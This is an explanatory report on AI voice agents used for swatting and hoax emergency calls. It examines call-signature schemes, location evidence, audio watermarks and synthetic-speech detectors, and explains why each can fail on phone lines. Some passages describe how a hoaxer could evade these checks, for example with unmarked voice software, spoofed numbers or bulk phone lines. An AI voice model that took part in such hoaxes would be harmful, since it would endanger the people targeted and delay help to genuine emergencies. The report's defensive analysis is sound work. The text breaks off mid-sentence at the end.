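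Even in normal conditions, police can receive more calls than they can respond to promptly. The City of Madison's *Daily Calls* (2026) reports that on 26 August 2026, police in Madison, Wisconsin, responded only to priority calls from 7.46 a.m. to 12.08 p.m., and again for 52 minutes that night, because of the number of calls for service. There is no sign that hoaxes were responsible. But if a city already has to postpone less urgent calls on a weekday morning, a few false reports of shootings could be enough to delay the urgent ones too.

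A hoaxer needs many calls, or long ones, to block phone lines, but the calls don't have to be believable. A few calls can be enough to tie up the available crews if each is convincing enough to send people out. A voice agent could help with either. If its stories varied enough, a dispatcher might mistake several false reports from across a city for an unusually bad night.

Police can free some crews once they suspect a hoax, but they may have to search a whole school or campus to be sure. They can also borrow crews from neighbouring towns, just as emergency call centres borrow call takers. This works less well if the neighbours are responding to false reports of their own, as some may have been on the morning of the Michigan school hoaxes.

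## Verifying the number, the location and the provider behind a call

A city that is short of call takers or police crews has to choose which reports to deal with first. Early in a call, the phone network can supply some evidence of whether the caller has a right to use the displayed number, roughly where the phone is, and which company put the call on the network. This evidence does not depend on how the voice sounds, so better voice synthesis does not weaken it.

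### How a phone company signs a number

STIR/SHAKEN is a system in which phone companies cryptographically sign the number a call displays. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) recounts that US law required companies to adopt it on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021, with extensions for some. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules, explains how the system works.

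The company that puts a call on the internet-based network rates how much it knows about the customer and the number as A, B or C. It puts this rating in a small record with the calling number and its own name. It signs the record with a private key that only it holds, then sends the record with the call, along with the address of the matching public key. The company that delivers the call fetches the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if anybody has changed the number since the record was signed.

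A signature would prove little if anyone could make one, so each company needs a certificate from one of 11 approved certification authorities. The certificate confirms the company's identity. Certificates expire, and a company must show that it is still entitled to one before it can get another.

| Level | What the signing company asserts | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call on the network, can identify the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to the number | A carrier's own subscriber |
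| B (partial) | It put the call on the network and can identify the customer, but has not confirmed the right to the number | A business that got its numbers from another company |
| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller, or cannot meet the conditions for A or B | A call arriving from abroad |

Even a correctly assigned A attestation doesn't show who is speaking or whether the report is true. The "customer" is whoever holds the account, and somebody else may have picked up the phone or broken into the account. A call from the mother in Fountain who believed a fake picture of an intruder could have had an A. A B or C means only that the provider doesn't know enough to rule out spoofing.

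A call signature helps against one trick if the provider signs honestly. According to the Public Safety Threat Alliance, some swatters display a neighbour's number or the victim's own landline, which makes the call appear to come from the scene. A provider that had checked the caller's right to use that number would not give the call an A-level attestation.

### Companies that sign without checking

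Many phone companies do not check whether a caller has the right to use a number. In 2024 the FCC found that Lingo Telecom had given A-level signatures to 3,978 spoofed calls carrying an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's general assurance about the numbers. The industry standard makes this possible by letting each company decide what counts as a legitimate right to use a number.

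Other figures in the FCC's proposal suggest that Lingo was not unusual. Numeracle, a caller-identity company, reported that 48 per cent of illegal calls carried an A attestation. The American Bankers Association found an A or a B on more than half of 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and health care providers. Transaction Network Services, which analyses call traffic, found that in the first half of 2025 certain top-tier carriers gave an A to about 8 per cent of their calls from invalid numbers, while smaller carriers gave an A to 57 per cent of theirs.

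Some of these figures come from companies that sell caller-identity or call-analysis services. All of them cover scams and nuisance calls, so they don't measure how many swatting calls carry an A. They still show that a call taker who saw an A would need to know which company had assigned it.

Two common arrangements make it hard to sign calls honestly. A customer may get a number from one company and make calls through another, which cannot tell whether the number belongs to the customer. Or the customer may buy service from a reseller, so the company that signs the call knows the reseller but not the caller. The FCC proposes that a company may award an A if it assigned the number itself, or if a business customer that provides phone service shows it a certificate from the company that assigned the number. A general promise like the one Lingo accepted would not count. The proposed base penalty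 is $1,000 for each improperly signed call, which would have totaled almost $4 million for Lingo's calls.

### How far signatures reach emergency call centres

Signatures were designed for ordinary calls. *Assertion Values for Resource Priority Header and SIP Priority Header Claims* (RFC 9027), by Dolly and Wendt, extends them to emergency calls. It is a proposed standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet.

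The extension mainly protects call priority. When a network is congested, equipment can prioritise calls with an emergency label, so anyone who could forge the label could take capacity from real emergencies. Under RFC 9027, a company with authority over these labels signs the priority level, currently a number from 0 to 4, together with the calling number, the time and the emergency service as the destination. If a company along the route changes the priority, it must sign the new value.

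A second signed label marks a call from the centre back to the original caller. Some networks give these callbacks special routing, and the signature lets them first confirm that a call is a callback. An industry standard from the SIP Forum sets out a procedure for phone companies to use both kinds of signature. None of the signed fields describes the emergency or records whether the voice is human.

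The more than 2,200 centres covered by NG911 requests could receive signatures once the carriers comply. There seems to be no public count of the calls that arrive signed, so it is unclear how widely the standard is used. The FCC expects its proposals to help reduce spoofing once emergency calls travel entirely over internet technology, but it is still asking how they would work where old and new equipment are mixed.

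The most basic gap is old equipment. STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based networks, so a call that crosses an older section loses its signature. The next internet-based company can sign the call again, but only at level C, the lowest, because it did not originate the call. An ordinary person's call can therefore arrive with a level C signature or none.

Calls from abroad normally get a C from the gateway company that brings them into the country, but a foreign hoaxer can avoid this by using an American internet phone service. The bankers' association believes that most illegal calls enter the network inside the United States, often through companies the callers set up there, which then connect a person overseas. Even the calls traced from Louisiana to Ethiopia could have carried an A if the provider had considered an email address enough to identify the customer.

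On a non-emergency line, the signature goes to the phone company that serves the police department, and the department's phone system may not be able to display the result. If city hall staff take the call and transfer it, as they did in Wichita in 2017, the dispatcher may see only city hall's number. Non-emergency lines need verification more than 911 does because anyone in the world can call them.

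A phone without service is not tied to a customer, so a carrier cannot confirm anyone's right to a number. The FCC has asked whether its proposals would lead companies to block 911 calls from these phones.

### How far to trust the location

In an NG911 system, a call arrives with either a location or a link that the centre's equipment uses to fetch one from the carrier's server. The link is useful for mobile phones because the centre can request an updated location as the caller moves. How the carrier determined the location matters more than whether it arrives with the call or through a link.

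Landline addresses are hard to fake. A mobile phone usually works out its own position from satellites and nearby Wi-Fi, while the network can make a rougher estimate from its towers. The phone's own reading is more precise, but it is only as trustworthy as the software on the phone. The tower estimate is harder to fake from a distance, because a radio signal has to reach the tower. If the two positions agree, that is good evidence of where the phone is, but if they are a hundred miles apart, the call taker should not trust the phone's reading just because it is more precise.

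VoIP locations are least reliable when they depend on an address that the subscriber typed in, because any real address passes NG911's validation check, even if the caller has never been there. An RFC 9027 signature does not solve this problem, because it does not cover the location.

The most useful result is often a conflict between the phone's location and the caller's story. If a caller claims to be hiding in a university library and the network places the phone in another state, the caller is probably lying about being there. This test applies only to callers who claim to be at the scene, because many honest people report emergencies from a distance, such as a daughter whose father collapses while she is on the phone with him. Even a correct location can mislead, as it did in the Lawrence kidnapping scam.

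### Hiding a proof of identity in the sound

Old telephone switches strip signatures from calls but still carry the sound. *CALLSHIELD* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets a caller's phone prove its identity within the call audio. The software adds a watermark, a change to the speech that a program can read but listeners should barely notice. It hides one bit in every 40 milliseconds of speech, or 25 bits a second.

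The two phones must already share a secret key. The caller's phone first sends a short signal to request authentication. The receiving phone replies with a challenge that includes a fresh random number. The caller's phone computes a response from the challenge and the secret key, and the receiving phone does the same calculation and compares the results. If they match, the receiving phone sends a final confirmation. A recording of an earlier call would fail because the random number would be different.

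The researchers tested this on recorded American phone conversations sent through a simulated phone channel. With clean audio, 86 per cent of attempts succeeded the first time. Resending failed messages up to the limit, with a stronger watermark each time, raised the overall rate to 99.2 per cent. With part of the sound band filtered out, resending raised success from 62 to 95 per cent. The distortions they describe were noise, echo, filtering and changes in volume, but a real mobile call also compresses speech, which could damage the watermark in other ways.

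CallShield's reported false acceptance rate is zero for attackers without the key. This follows from the design, because there is no known way to compute the right response without the key. The rate does not cover a stolen phone or an enrolled phone that plays a synthetic voice, because CallShield identifies the phone that holds the key, not the speaker.

The delay is a serious problem for emergency calls. The challenge and the response are each 526 bits long, including error correction and a marker to show where the message starts, so each takes about 21 seconds to send at 25 bits a second. The whole exchange took 55 seconds when everything worked the first time and 63 seconds on average with retries. By then, a call taker may already have passed the case to dispatch. Many of the first-time failures came during silence or long, low vowels, so a caller who whispers or cannot speak would probably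 have more trouble than one who talks normally.

The need for a shared key is harder to overcome. A centre would need one for every person who might call it, including visitors, and both the caller and the centre would need the software. CallShield would be more practical between parties who know each other in advance. For example, a hospital's security office could share a key with the local centre, though a nurse calling from her own mobile would still have no key. Call-takers would have reason to ask extra questions if a caller claimed to be from the security office but the call wasn't authenticated.

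### A watermark made from a moving mouth

A newer design tries to show that a live person is producing the speech. In *ULTRASOUND WATERMARK* (Hao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the caller's phone emits sound at 20 kilohertz and above, too high for most people to hear. The sound bounces off the caller's mouth, jaw and cheeks, and the phone's microphone picks up the echoes. Software combines the echoes with the speech to make a watermark, and a detector on the other phone checks whether the speech matches the facial movements.

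The researchers recorded 22 people reading ten sentences typical of scam calls, using eight phones in four kinds of place. With clean audio, the detector accepted 93 per cent of genuine speech. The table shows how often it wrongly accepted an attack.

| Attack | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| Replayed or synthetic speech with no ultrasound | 1% |
| Replayed or synthetic speech with unrelated mouth movements | 0% |
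| Synthetic speech with another person's matching mouth movements | 30% |
| Replayed speech with another person's matching mouth movements | 37% |
| Replayed speech that already had a watermark, with matching mouth movements | 46% |

The system is therefore very good at catching a program that plays speech into a call and much weaker against someone who mimes along to the speech. Its performance also depends heavily on the connection. AAC, a common form of audio compression, cut the acceptance of genuine speech from 93 to 1 per cent. In a separate test with the coding used on ordinary digital phone lines, the detector still recognised 98 per cent of genuine speech. It wrongly accepted 19 per cent of the speech it should have rejected, both with and without that coding.

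Both phones need the app, and the prototype ran over an internet call between two apps. An emergency call normally goes through the phone's own dialler to a centre that has no such detector. Even if every phone maker and every centre installed it, rejecting calls that failed the test would block 7 per cent of genuine speakers on a clean line. It would also block people who use a machine to speak for them.

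A hoaxer who simply talks into the phone, as the Purgatory caller did, would pass. Hao and colleagues aimed to stop callers from impersonating someone the listener knows, but a call taker usually does not know the caller.

### Why an absent watermark proves so little

Both designs mark genuine callers. A company that makes speech software can instead mark all the audio its software produces. If a call taker's equipment detected such a mark, that would be strong evidence that the voice was synthetic, though not that the report was false.

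The method works only if whoever makes the voice cooperates. A hoaxer can choose software that adds no mark, including speech programs older than generative AI. Someone who runs a model on their own computer may be able to skip the marking step. The phone line may also remove the mark. Rabhi and colleagues note that AudioSeal, a well-known system for marking synthetic speech, works on one-second clips sampled 16,000 times a second, twice the rate of the phone audio they used.

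When a call has no mark, the voice may be human or come from unmarked software, or the line may have destroyed the mark. Marking genuine callers instead has a similar weakness, because as long as few people have the app, nearly every unmarked call comes from someone who never installed it. Detectors that look for traces speech software leaves by accident do not require cooperation, but they make other errors.

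### Checking customers before they can call

Because a centre cannot check much during a call, regulators are shifting more of the checking to the companies that sell phone service. A US provider must already take "affirmative, effective measures" to stop customers from making illegal calls, which includes knowing who they are. The rule does not specify what a provider must ask them, and the one that NPR's reporter tried in 2022 asked only for an email address.

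The FCC's April 2026 proposal, *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls*, would require providers to collect at least a customer's name, physical address, government identity number and another phone number before letting them make calls. Customers who make many calls would also have to say what the service was for and give the internet addresses they would call from. The FCC lists floods of calls to emergency centres among the harms it wants to prevent. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *FCC seeks more prescriptive “know your customer” obligations for originating providers* (2026), providers would have to verify the information, check it again if something looked wrong and keep it for four years after the customer left.

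These checks would do more against floods of false reports than against single hoaxes. A hoaxer might get one number with a stolen identity or a hacked account. Someone trying to get enough lines for a hundred voice agents would have to deceive many providers or explain to one why a new customer wants so many. Prepaid SIM cards could undermine the checks, since shops may sell them without asking many questions. The FCC has asked what carriers know about prepaid buyers and how they handle bulk purchases, but it has not settled on a rule.

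The checks might also make it harder for honest customers without a fixed address or an identity document to get a phone, and every provider would hold more private information that thieves could steal. The FCC asks about privacy and burdens on consumers but has not yet weighed them against the number of illegal calls the rule would prevent.

Some providers may not want to know who their customers are, so other rules apply to the providers themselves. Each must describe its precautions in a public FCC database, which holds more than 11,000 filings. Other companies may accept calls directly from a provider only if it is listed there. In July 2026 the FCC proposed making it harder for bad providers to get into the database or return after removal. In *Numbering Policies for Modern Communications* (2026), the FCC also adopted new conditions for VoIP companies that obtain phone numbers directly,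 partly to keep numbers away from illegal callers.

Makers of voice agents could also help prevent false reports. Federal law already forbids using automatic dialling systems to call 911, or the emergency lines of hospitals, fire services and police, except in an emergency. A company that hosts voice agents could enforce much of this rule by blocking calls to 911. Non-emergency lines are harder to block because they look like any other phone number, so the company would need an up-to-date list of thousands of them. A total block would also stop genuine calls for help, and it would not stop a hoaxer who built a voice agent from freely available parts.

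### Tracing a call back

To trace a call, investigators ask the company that delivered it which company handed it over, and repeat the question at each step until they reach the company that served the caller. A signature can shorten the search because it identifies the company that signed the call. If a gateway signed the call at level C, the search inside the United States ends at that gateway, and the next company is abroad.

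Tracing seldom helps during the call. The Public Safety Threat Alliance reports that swatters route calls through foreign gateways and several carriers, and hide their internet connections behind other people's, which makes it almost impossible to locate them in real time. Even a quick trace may lead only to an account in a false name.

Reporting a hoax call quickly could stop later ones. If the Louisiana hoaxer's provider had learned of the first hoax within an hour, it could have closed the account before most of the others. The FCC has asked whether 911 authorities should be able to report spoofed calls to it and to the body that oversees certificates, and whether phone companies should have to report suspicious 911 calls. The certificate body can withdraw a company's right to sign calls, and the FCC suggests ten business days as a possible limit for that body to review the evidence. That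 is far too slow to end an attack, but it might discourage a provider from tolerating the next one.

### Ranking calls without refusing them

Suppose that 80 per cent of hoax calls and 10 per cent of genuine calls arrive with a C or no signature. These figures are invented, and they are generous to the system, given how many illegal calls carry an A. The chance that a badly signed call is genuine depends on how common hoaxes were to begin with:

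chance that it is genuine = 0.1*g* ÷ (0.1*g* + 0.8(1 − *g*))

Here *g* is the share of all such reports that are genuine. If half are genuine, a badly signed report still has an 11 per cent chance of being true, and if only one in ten is genuine, the chance is 1.4 per cent. Both exceed the threshold of about 1 per cent for sending a crew in the earlier example of a reported shooting. The threshold for answering the phone should be lower still, because answering takes only a minute or two of a call taker's time and sending a crew uses far more resources.

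Refusing calls would also affect some groups more than others. Convo, which provides sign-language interpreters for calls by deaf people, told the FCC that its phone company planned to give its users' calls a C. The signing rules do not fit calls that pass through an interpreter. US rules already forbid phone companies to block a 911 call unless, in the FCC's summary, they know "without a doubt" that it is unlawful, and a missing signature or an odd location is not enough to establish that.

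A centre can reasonably use the same evidence to decide the order in which it answers a flood of calls. If 20 calls are waiting for five call takers, it makes sense to answer first those with a trustworthy signature and a location near the emergency, as long as the others keep their place and somebody eventually answers them. When call takers are free, the centre has no reason to rank calls. In a swatting case, a false number or a distant location can also give officers already on their way a reason to approach the house more cautiously.

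## Telling synthetic speech from human speech on a phone line

A call taker can judge by ear whether the voice on the line is human, and software can try to judge this from traces in the sound. Signatures and locations don't show it. Even a correct judgment would not show whether the report is true, but it could be a reason to ask more questions.

### What listeners can hear

For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), Müller and Choong ran an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements. Players heard one English clip at a time, could replay it as often as they liked, and judged it real or fake. About half the clips were real, and the others came from 138 speech generators. Players correctly identified 71.2 per cent of the fakes but only 64.1 per cent of the real recordings, compared with about 50 per cent of each for random guessing.

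A similar game in 2021 had produced almost the same score for fakes but 72.7 per cent for real speech, and Müller and Choong conclude that people now distrust real voices more. Another possible explanation is that the new recordings were harder to judge, since two of the three collections that supplied the real speech came out after the 2021 game. Scores for fakes also varied by generator, with players catching about 75 per cent of those from one older type of software but only 61.3 per cent of those from commercial services.

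In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners recognised AI-generated voices about 60 per cent of the time. Listeners judged a clone and the original voice to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time. The second finding matters mainly for fake kidnapping calls to families.

Smaller studies have found even worse performance. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, 22 people each judged 16 clips of scam calls and were right only 37.5 per cent of the time. The nine who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes did little better, averaging 6.4 clips out of 16. With so few clips, a handful of misleading ones could explain the low scores. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 people marked the synthetic parts of recordings, and they also did worse than chance when the whole recording was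 synthetic. Yet they rated real and synthetic speech differently on qualities such as how mechanical or expressive the voice sounded, so they seem to have heard a difference without realising that it indicated synthetic speech.

Answering 911 is quite different from these tasks. People in a listening test know that many clips are fake, while a call taker usually has no reason to expect a fake voice and is busy with an emergency. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) gave 30 people a simple memory task while they listened to real and cloned newsreaders. The extra task did not generally make them less accurate. But a call taker may have to type in an address while somebody screams, which is very different from doing a memory task while listening to a calm newsreader.

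Gohsen and colleagues also reviewed earlier studies, in which listeners tended to take emotion, stutters and breathing in the expected places as signs of a real person, and a monotonous or robotic voice as a sign of a fake. The call takers in the APCO survey described much the same signs of AI, though newer software can reproduce even the breathing.

A call taker has the advantage of talking with the caller. *Human or Machine? (2026)* collected 2,968 judgements of dialogues involving nine speech-to-speech systems and 28 people, and none of the systems passed as human, though newer ones may do better. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* raises the possibility that people who often hear AI-generated speech are better at recognising it. Call takers have unusual experience of how frightened people talk, but they seldom find out whether a doubtful voice was synthetic. Even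 the players in Müller and Choong's game, who got the answer after every clip, improved only from 67 per cent accuracy in the first five rounds to 71 per cent after fifteen.

### From sound to score

Automatic detectors look for patterns that people may not hear. Pindrop sells detection software that works out what kind of vocal tract could have produced a sound. In NPR's *Using AI to detect AI-generated deepfakes can work for audio*, Amit Gupta of Pindrop said the software had matched one fraudster's voice to a person with a seven-foot neck.

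Most recent detectors learn the patterns from examples instead. *AUDDT* (Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design and reports tests of it on 31 collections of recordings. The software converts the sound to 16,000 samples a second and keeps the first four seconds, adding silence if the clip is shorter. It then passes the result to a large speech model already trained on 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages. This model describes each brief slice of sound with a list of numbers, called features.

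A smaller program, the classifier, combines the features into one score. Developers train the detector on clips labelled real or fake, so a high score means the new clip resembles the fake examples. The software flags the clip if its score is above a threshold.

The first four seconds of an emergency call may contain only breathing, a siren or the call taker's own greeting, so a centre would need to isolate the caller's speech before a detector like this could be useful.

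### Misses, false alarms and the equal error rate

A detector can miss a synthetic voice or raise a false alarm about a human one. Researchers measure the two separately:

miss rate = synthetic clips it fails to flag ÷ all synthetic clips

false alarm rate = human clips it flags ÷ all human clips

Suppose a detector scores ten clips on a scale from 0 to 100. The five human clips get 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60, and the five synthetic clips get 30, 55, 65, 70 and 75. The detector's error rates depend on where its owner sets the threshold.

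| Flag every score above | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40% | 0% |
| 50 | 20% | 20% |
| 60 | 0% | 40% |

The equal error rate is the value of both error rates at the threshold where they are equal, which is 20 per cent here. It lets researchers compare detectors with a single number, where 0 is perfect and 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

The equal error rate can make a detector look better than it would be in use. Suppose a bad phone line adds 25 points to every score. The detector still separates the clips equally well, so its equal error rate stays at 20 per cent, but at a threshold of 75. A centre, however, has to choose its threshold in advance. If it had chosen 50, its false alarm rate would double to 40 per cent. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues prefer to report accuracy at a fixed threshold. Neither measure accounts for how rare hoaxes are, which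 also affects how likely a flagged call is to be one.

### What the phone line does to the evidence

A traditional phone call carries only sound between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, while newer mobile calls can carry up to about 7,000. A program called a codec then compresses the speech, and on a poor connection some data packets never arrive. Engineers designed phone systems to keep words understandable, without aiming to preserve the faint traces that detectors use.

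Some detectors rely heavily on high-frequency noise, much of which a narrowband phone call removes. *SWIFT* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports equal error rates as low as 0.03 per cent for one such detector, but that figure is a poor guide to how the detector would perform on a narrowband call.

In *Benchmarking Audio Deepfake Detection Robustness in Real-world Communication Scenarios*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested deepfake detectors on simulated calls. They compressed 4,000 clips, half of them real, with six codecs used for mobile and internet calls, and simulated the loss of up to 20 per cent of the packets. Compression alone raised the equal error rates of three existing detectors by an average of 5.3, apparently in percentage points. Performance generally got worse as more packets were lost.

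The researchers then retrained the detectors on speech degraded in the same way, and the errors stopped rising. That is encouraging, but the test clips came from the same collections as the training clips and had gone through the same six codecs. A detector in a real call centre would have to deal with equipment and voices absent from its training data.

Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RTCFake*, sent speech through seven calling apps, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram. A detector trained on the original recordings had an equal error rate of 5.42 per cent on similar recordings. When the same kind of speech had passed through the apps, the detector's equal error rate averaged 13.79 per cent, ranging from 6.8 to 20.4 per cent depending on the app.

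Researchers found that sending speech through internet apps disturbed the fine detail in each slice of sound more than the overall character of each phoneme, the basic unit of speech such as an "s" or an "ah". They therefore trained a detector on matching clips from before and after transmission, and penalised it when its description of a phoneme changed between the two. This cut the average error on app audio to 6.77 per cent. The research did not test the public phone network, but many hoaxers use internet calling services, which may process speech in similar ways to the apps.

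Using real phone calls in training also helps. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025), written with telephone banking in mind, describes playing synthetic speech into calls from two models of smartphone or feeding it directly into a call. According to a summary of the paper, training on more realistic data improved accuracy by 39 per cent in the laboratory and 57 per cent on a real-world test, compared with conventional data. It also made more difference than using a larger model.

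Phones and calling apps often try to remove background noise, which may cause a detector to mistake real speech for synthetic speech. When Zhu and colleagues tested their detector on real recordings cleaned up by speech-enhancement software, it labelled 82 per cent of them fake. Some of that software rebuilds speech with generative AI, so noise removal on an ordinary phone may cause fewer errors. Still, a detector might be more likely to misclassify someone calling from beside a busy road because their phone is filtering out the traffic noise.

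### Neural codecs

A neural codec is a compression program that has learned from examples how to reduce speech to very little data and rebuild it at the other end. Many speech generators use the same kind of program to produce their final sound. A detector that has learned to associate traces of a neural codec with fake speech may therefore flag a real person whose voice was compressed by one.

In *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of compression on real and fake speech by compressing only the real clips, then only the fake ones, and measuring the errors each time. At low data rates, the codecs DAC and EnCodec mainly made real speech look fake. A third codec, X-Codec, had more effect on the traces in synthetic speech.

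One detector's equal error rate was 63.47 per cent on speech compressed with the DAC codec at its lowest rate, half a kilobit a second. An error rate above 50 per cent means the detector tends to rank real speech as more suspicious than synthetic speech. Kim and colleagues modified the codec to preserve more of the traces that detectors use. This cut the error rate to 13.66 per cent, and the speech did not sound noticeably worse than with an otherwise similar codec. The modification also helped two detectors that had not been used to develop it. But an emergency call centre could not make this change itself, because the codec belongs to the company that carries the speech.

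Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested seven detectors with seven neural codecs and also tried ordinary compression with MP3, AAC and Opus. The table shows one large detector's results on one collection of clips, alongside the results from the calling apps.

| Test | Equal error rate before | Equal error rate after |
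|---|---|---|
| Seven calling apps, trained on original audio (Xue and colleagues) | 5.42% | 13.79% |
| Seven calling apps, trained on matching clips (Xue and colleagues) | 4.84% | 6.77% |
| Ordinary compression to 24 kilobits a second (Abdullah and colleagues) | 1.01% | 9.8% |
| Ordinary compression to 12 kilobits a second (Abdullah and colleagues) | 1.01% | 35.67% |
| Seven neural codecs, on average (Abdullah and colleagues) | 1.01% | 51.2% |

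The detector's 1.01 per cent error rate did not hold for compressed speech. Its developers had trained it on real speech rebuilt by codecs as a stand-in for fakes, which probably taught it to treat signs of a codec as evidence that speech was fake.

Abdullah and colleagues also trained a new detector to produce similar descriptions of a clip before and after compression. On the same collection, this cut the average error under neural codecs from 41.93 to 9.82 per cent. But on recordings gathered from everyday sources, the error on compressed speech barely changed, and the error on uncompressed speech rose from 8.28 to 18.04 per cent. This suggests that a detector can become less sensitive to compression partly by getting worse at telling real speech from fake.

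These findings are mostly a warning for the future, because landlines and mobile networks still use conventional codecs at bit rates much higher than half a kilobit a second. Neural codecs such as Google's Lyra, which can carry understandable speech over very poor connections, could become more common in internet calls.

### Voices the detector has not met

Even on a perfect line, a detector may fail on speech from a generator missing from its training data. Zhu and colleagues tested a detector trained only on a 2019 collection. It was more than 90 per cent accurate on that collection and its direct successors. On two collections from newer types of generator, its accuracy was 96 per cent and 42 per cent, so a detector that does well on one new generator may still fail on another.

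Language also affected accuracy. The same detector was about 80 per cent accurate on two multilingual collections dominated by English and other European languages, but only 26 per cent on a Japanese one. Centres that take calls in several languages would need to test the detector in each one.

Newer training data does not necessarily solve the problem. Xue and colleagues trained the same design on each of eight public collections, and the equal error rates on their own clips ranged from about 34 to 50 per cent. The detector in Müller and Choong's game did much better, with 94.5 per cent accuracy overall, but its accuracy was only about 84 per cent on generators that build speech the way language models build text. That was still well above the players' accuracy. The very low error rates in *SWIFT* come from tests that used the same generators for training and test clips, so they do not measure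 how well a detector handles unfamiliar generators.

Developers can retrain a detector when a new generator appears, but they need to know about it first. In 2024, NPR told the company AI or Not which generator it had used in a test. The company then released an update that caught most of the clones but also flagged more of the real voices as synthetic.

### Independent tests of commercial detectors

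NPR's 2024 test of detectors used 84 short clips of three reporters, about half real and the rest cloned. Pindrop's detector got three wrong, AI Voice Detector got 20 wrong, and AI or Not got about half wrong. These results are now out of date, and a test with so few clips and only one voice generator could not show how well the products would detect clones from other generators.

The *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* from Podonos, a company that evaluates voice software, is much larger, with 4,524 English clips averaging under five seconds. Half are human, and the others come from about 25 recent generators. Podonos keeps the correct answers secret and scores each detector at the threshold its maker chose. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) reproduce the results from October 2026 in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. They work for Neural Defend, which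 came first, but Podonos did the scoring. The table shows six of the 28 systems.

| Detector | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Resemble DETECT-World | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Pindrop | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Hive | 2.4% | 30.5% |
| Reality Defender | 53.7% | 3.6% |
| NII AntiDeepfake (free to download) | 0.4% | 58.6% |

Thirteen systems were at least 95 per cent accurate, up from two in May. Nine of the eleven systems that anyone can download scored between 47.6 and 62.9 per cent, which is close to guessing. A centre that installed a free detector might therefore gain almost nothing. One that bought Reality Defender and used it as Podonos did could expect it to label more than half of human speakers as synthetic.

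The products are probably less accurate than their best results suggest. All the human clips come from three public collections, so a company could have legitimately trained its detector on the same recordings. Those collections consist mainly of people reading aloud, which is very different from a panicked phone call. Since Podonos stopped running commercial products itself, companies have also run their own detectors on the clips and sent in the answers. This would not help them cheat if the labels stayed secret, but it means nobody has watched the newer products work on a live call.

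Some detectors also reject short clips. Reality Defender rejected 17.2 per cent of the files, including every clip shorter than 1.5 seconds, and its error rates in the table cover only the files it accepted. Many useful answers in an emergency, such as "yes" or "upstairs", are shorter than that. Speed is less of a problem, as Neural Defend reports that its larger model needs about an eighth of a second per clip.

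Podonos has made versions of the same clips that simulate phone calls, using codecs for landline, mobile and internet services. The words remain easy to follow, and speech recognition software got only 4 to 11 per cent of them wrong in the narrowband versions, depending on the codec. But Selvarajan and colleagues note that no detector had published results on these versions yet, so the leaderboard cannot show which product would work best on a phone line.

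### No published test on emergency calls

No detector appears to have been tested on real emergency calls in any published study. None of the 31 collections that Zhu and colleagues used consists of emergency calls. Only three focus on emotional speech, and only one on vocal sounds such as laughter. Zhu and colleagues warn that a detector exposed to so little human expression may mistake it for a sign of synthesis. If that happened on a 911 line, the callers in the greatest distress would be the most likely to be wrongly flagged as synthetic.

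Gunfire needs a different test from speech. When Zhu and colleagues tested their speech detector on synthetic background sounds, its average equal error rate was about 52 per cent, and at its normal threshold it detected only about a third of the fakes. A better detector for sound effects might improve on that, but it could not expose a recording of a real gunshot played during a false call, because the gunshot would be genuine.

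Centres already record their calls, so researchers could start testing a detector with genuine calls whose outcome is known. They would need to send synthetic speech through the same phone lines and equipment, include generators that were not used to develop the detector, and fix the threshold before seeing the results. If the detector raised no false alarms in 300 genuine calls, its true false alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 per cent. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 genuine calls without a false alarm. Callers who are crying, whispering or struggling to breathe would need a separate sample of that size, because a low average error rate across mostly calm callers could hide a high rate among them.

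## Questioning callers, sorting calls and deciding what to send

No synthetic-voice detector has a published track record on emergency calls, so call takers still have to judge a doubtful report by what the caller says and what other people can confirm. They often do this while a crew is on its way.

### Which warning signs a voice agent would remove

In August 2026 the FBI updated its list of warning signs for swatting. The list is for the public, but call takers encounter the same signs. The FBI advised people to consider them "in context and not individually". It doesn't say how often each sign appears in hoaxes or genuine calls, so the last two columns of this table are informed guesses.

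| Warning sign | Effect of a good voice agent | Genuine callers who may show it |
|---|---|---|
| Internet phone number, or one that is blocked or shows all zeros or nines | None | People who use internet phones or phones without service |
| Call to a non-emergency line | None | Someone reporting an emergency in another town, whom 911 would connect to the wrong centre |
| Call from outside the United States | None | A relative abroad |
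| No other callers | Little, unless several agents pose as witnesses | The only person who knows about an emergency in a home |
| Vague or changing answers | Fewer contradictions, perhaps more invented details | Someone who is hurt or confused |
| Mispronounced local names | Removes most mistakes | A visitor |
| Calm or scripted speech | Removes it | Someone in shock, or a nurse used to emergencies |

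The first three signs depend on the phone line, so they would be the same whether a person or a program was speaking. The lack of other callers is a sign because a real shooting in a busy school would normally produce many calls within minutes, as hundreds of people would hear it. But more calls do not prove that a shooting is real. Several followed the first in the Villanova hoax, and voice agents would make it easier for one hoaxer to pose as several witnesses.

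The last two signs concern how the caller speaks, and good speech software can sound frightened and pronounce most place names correctly.

How useful a sign is depends on how much more often it appears in hoaxes than in genuine reports:

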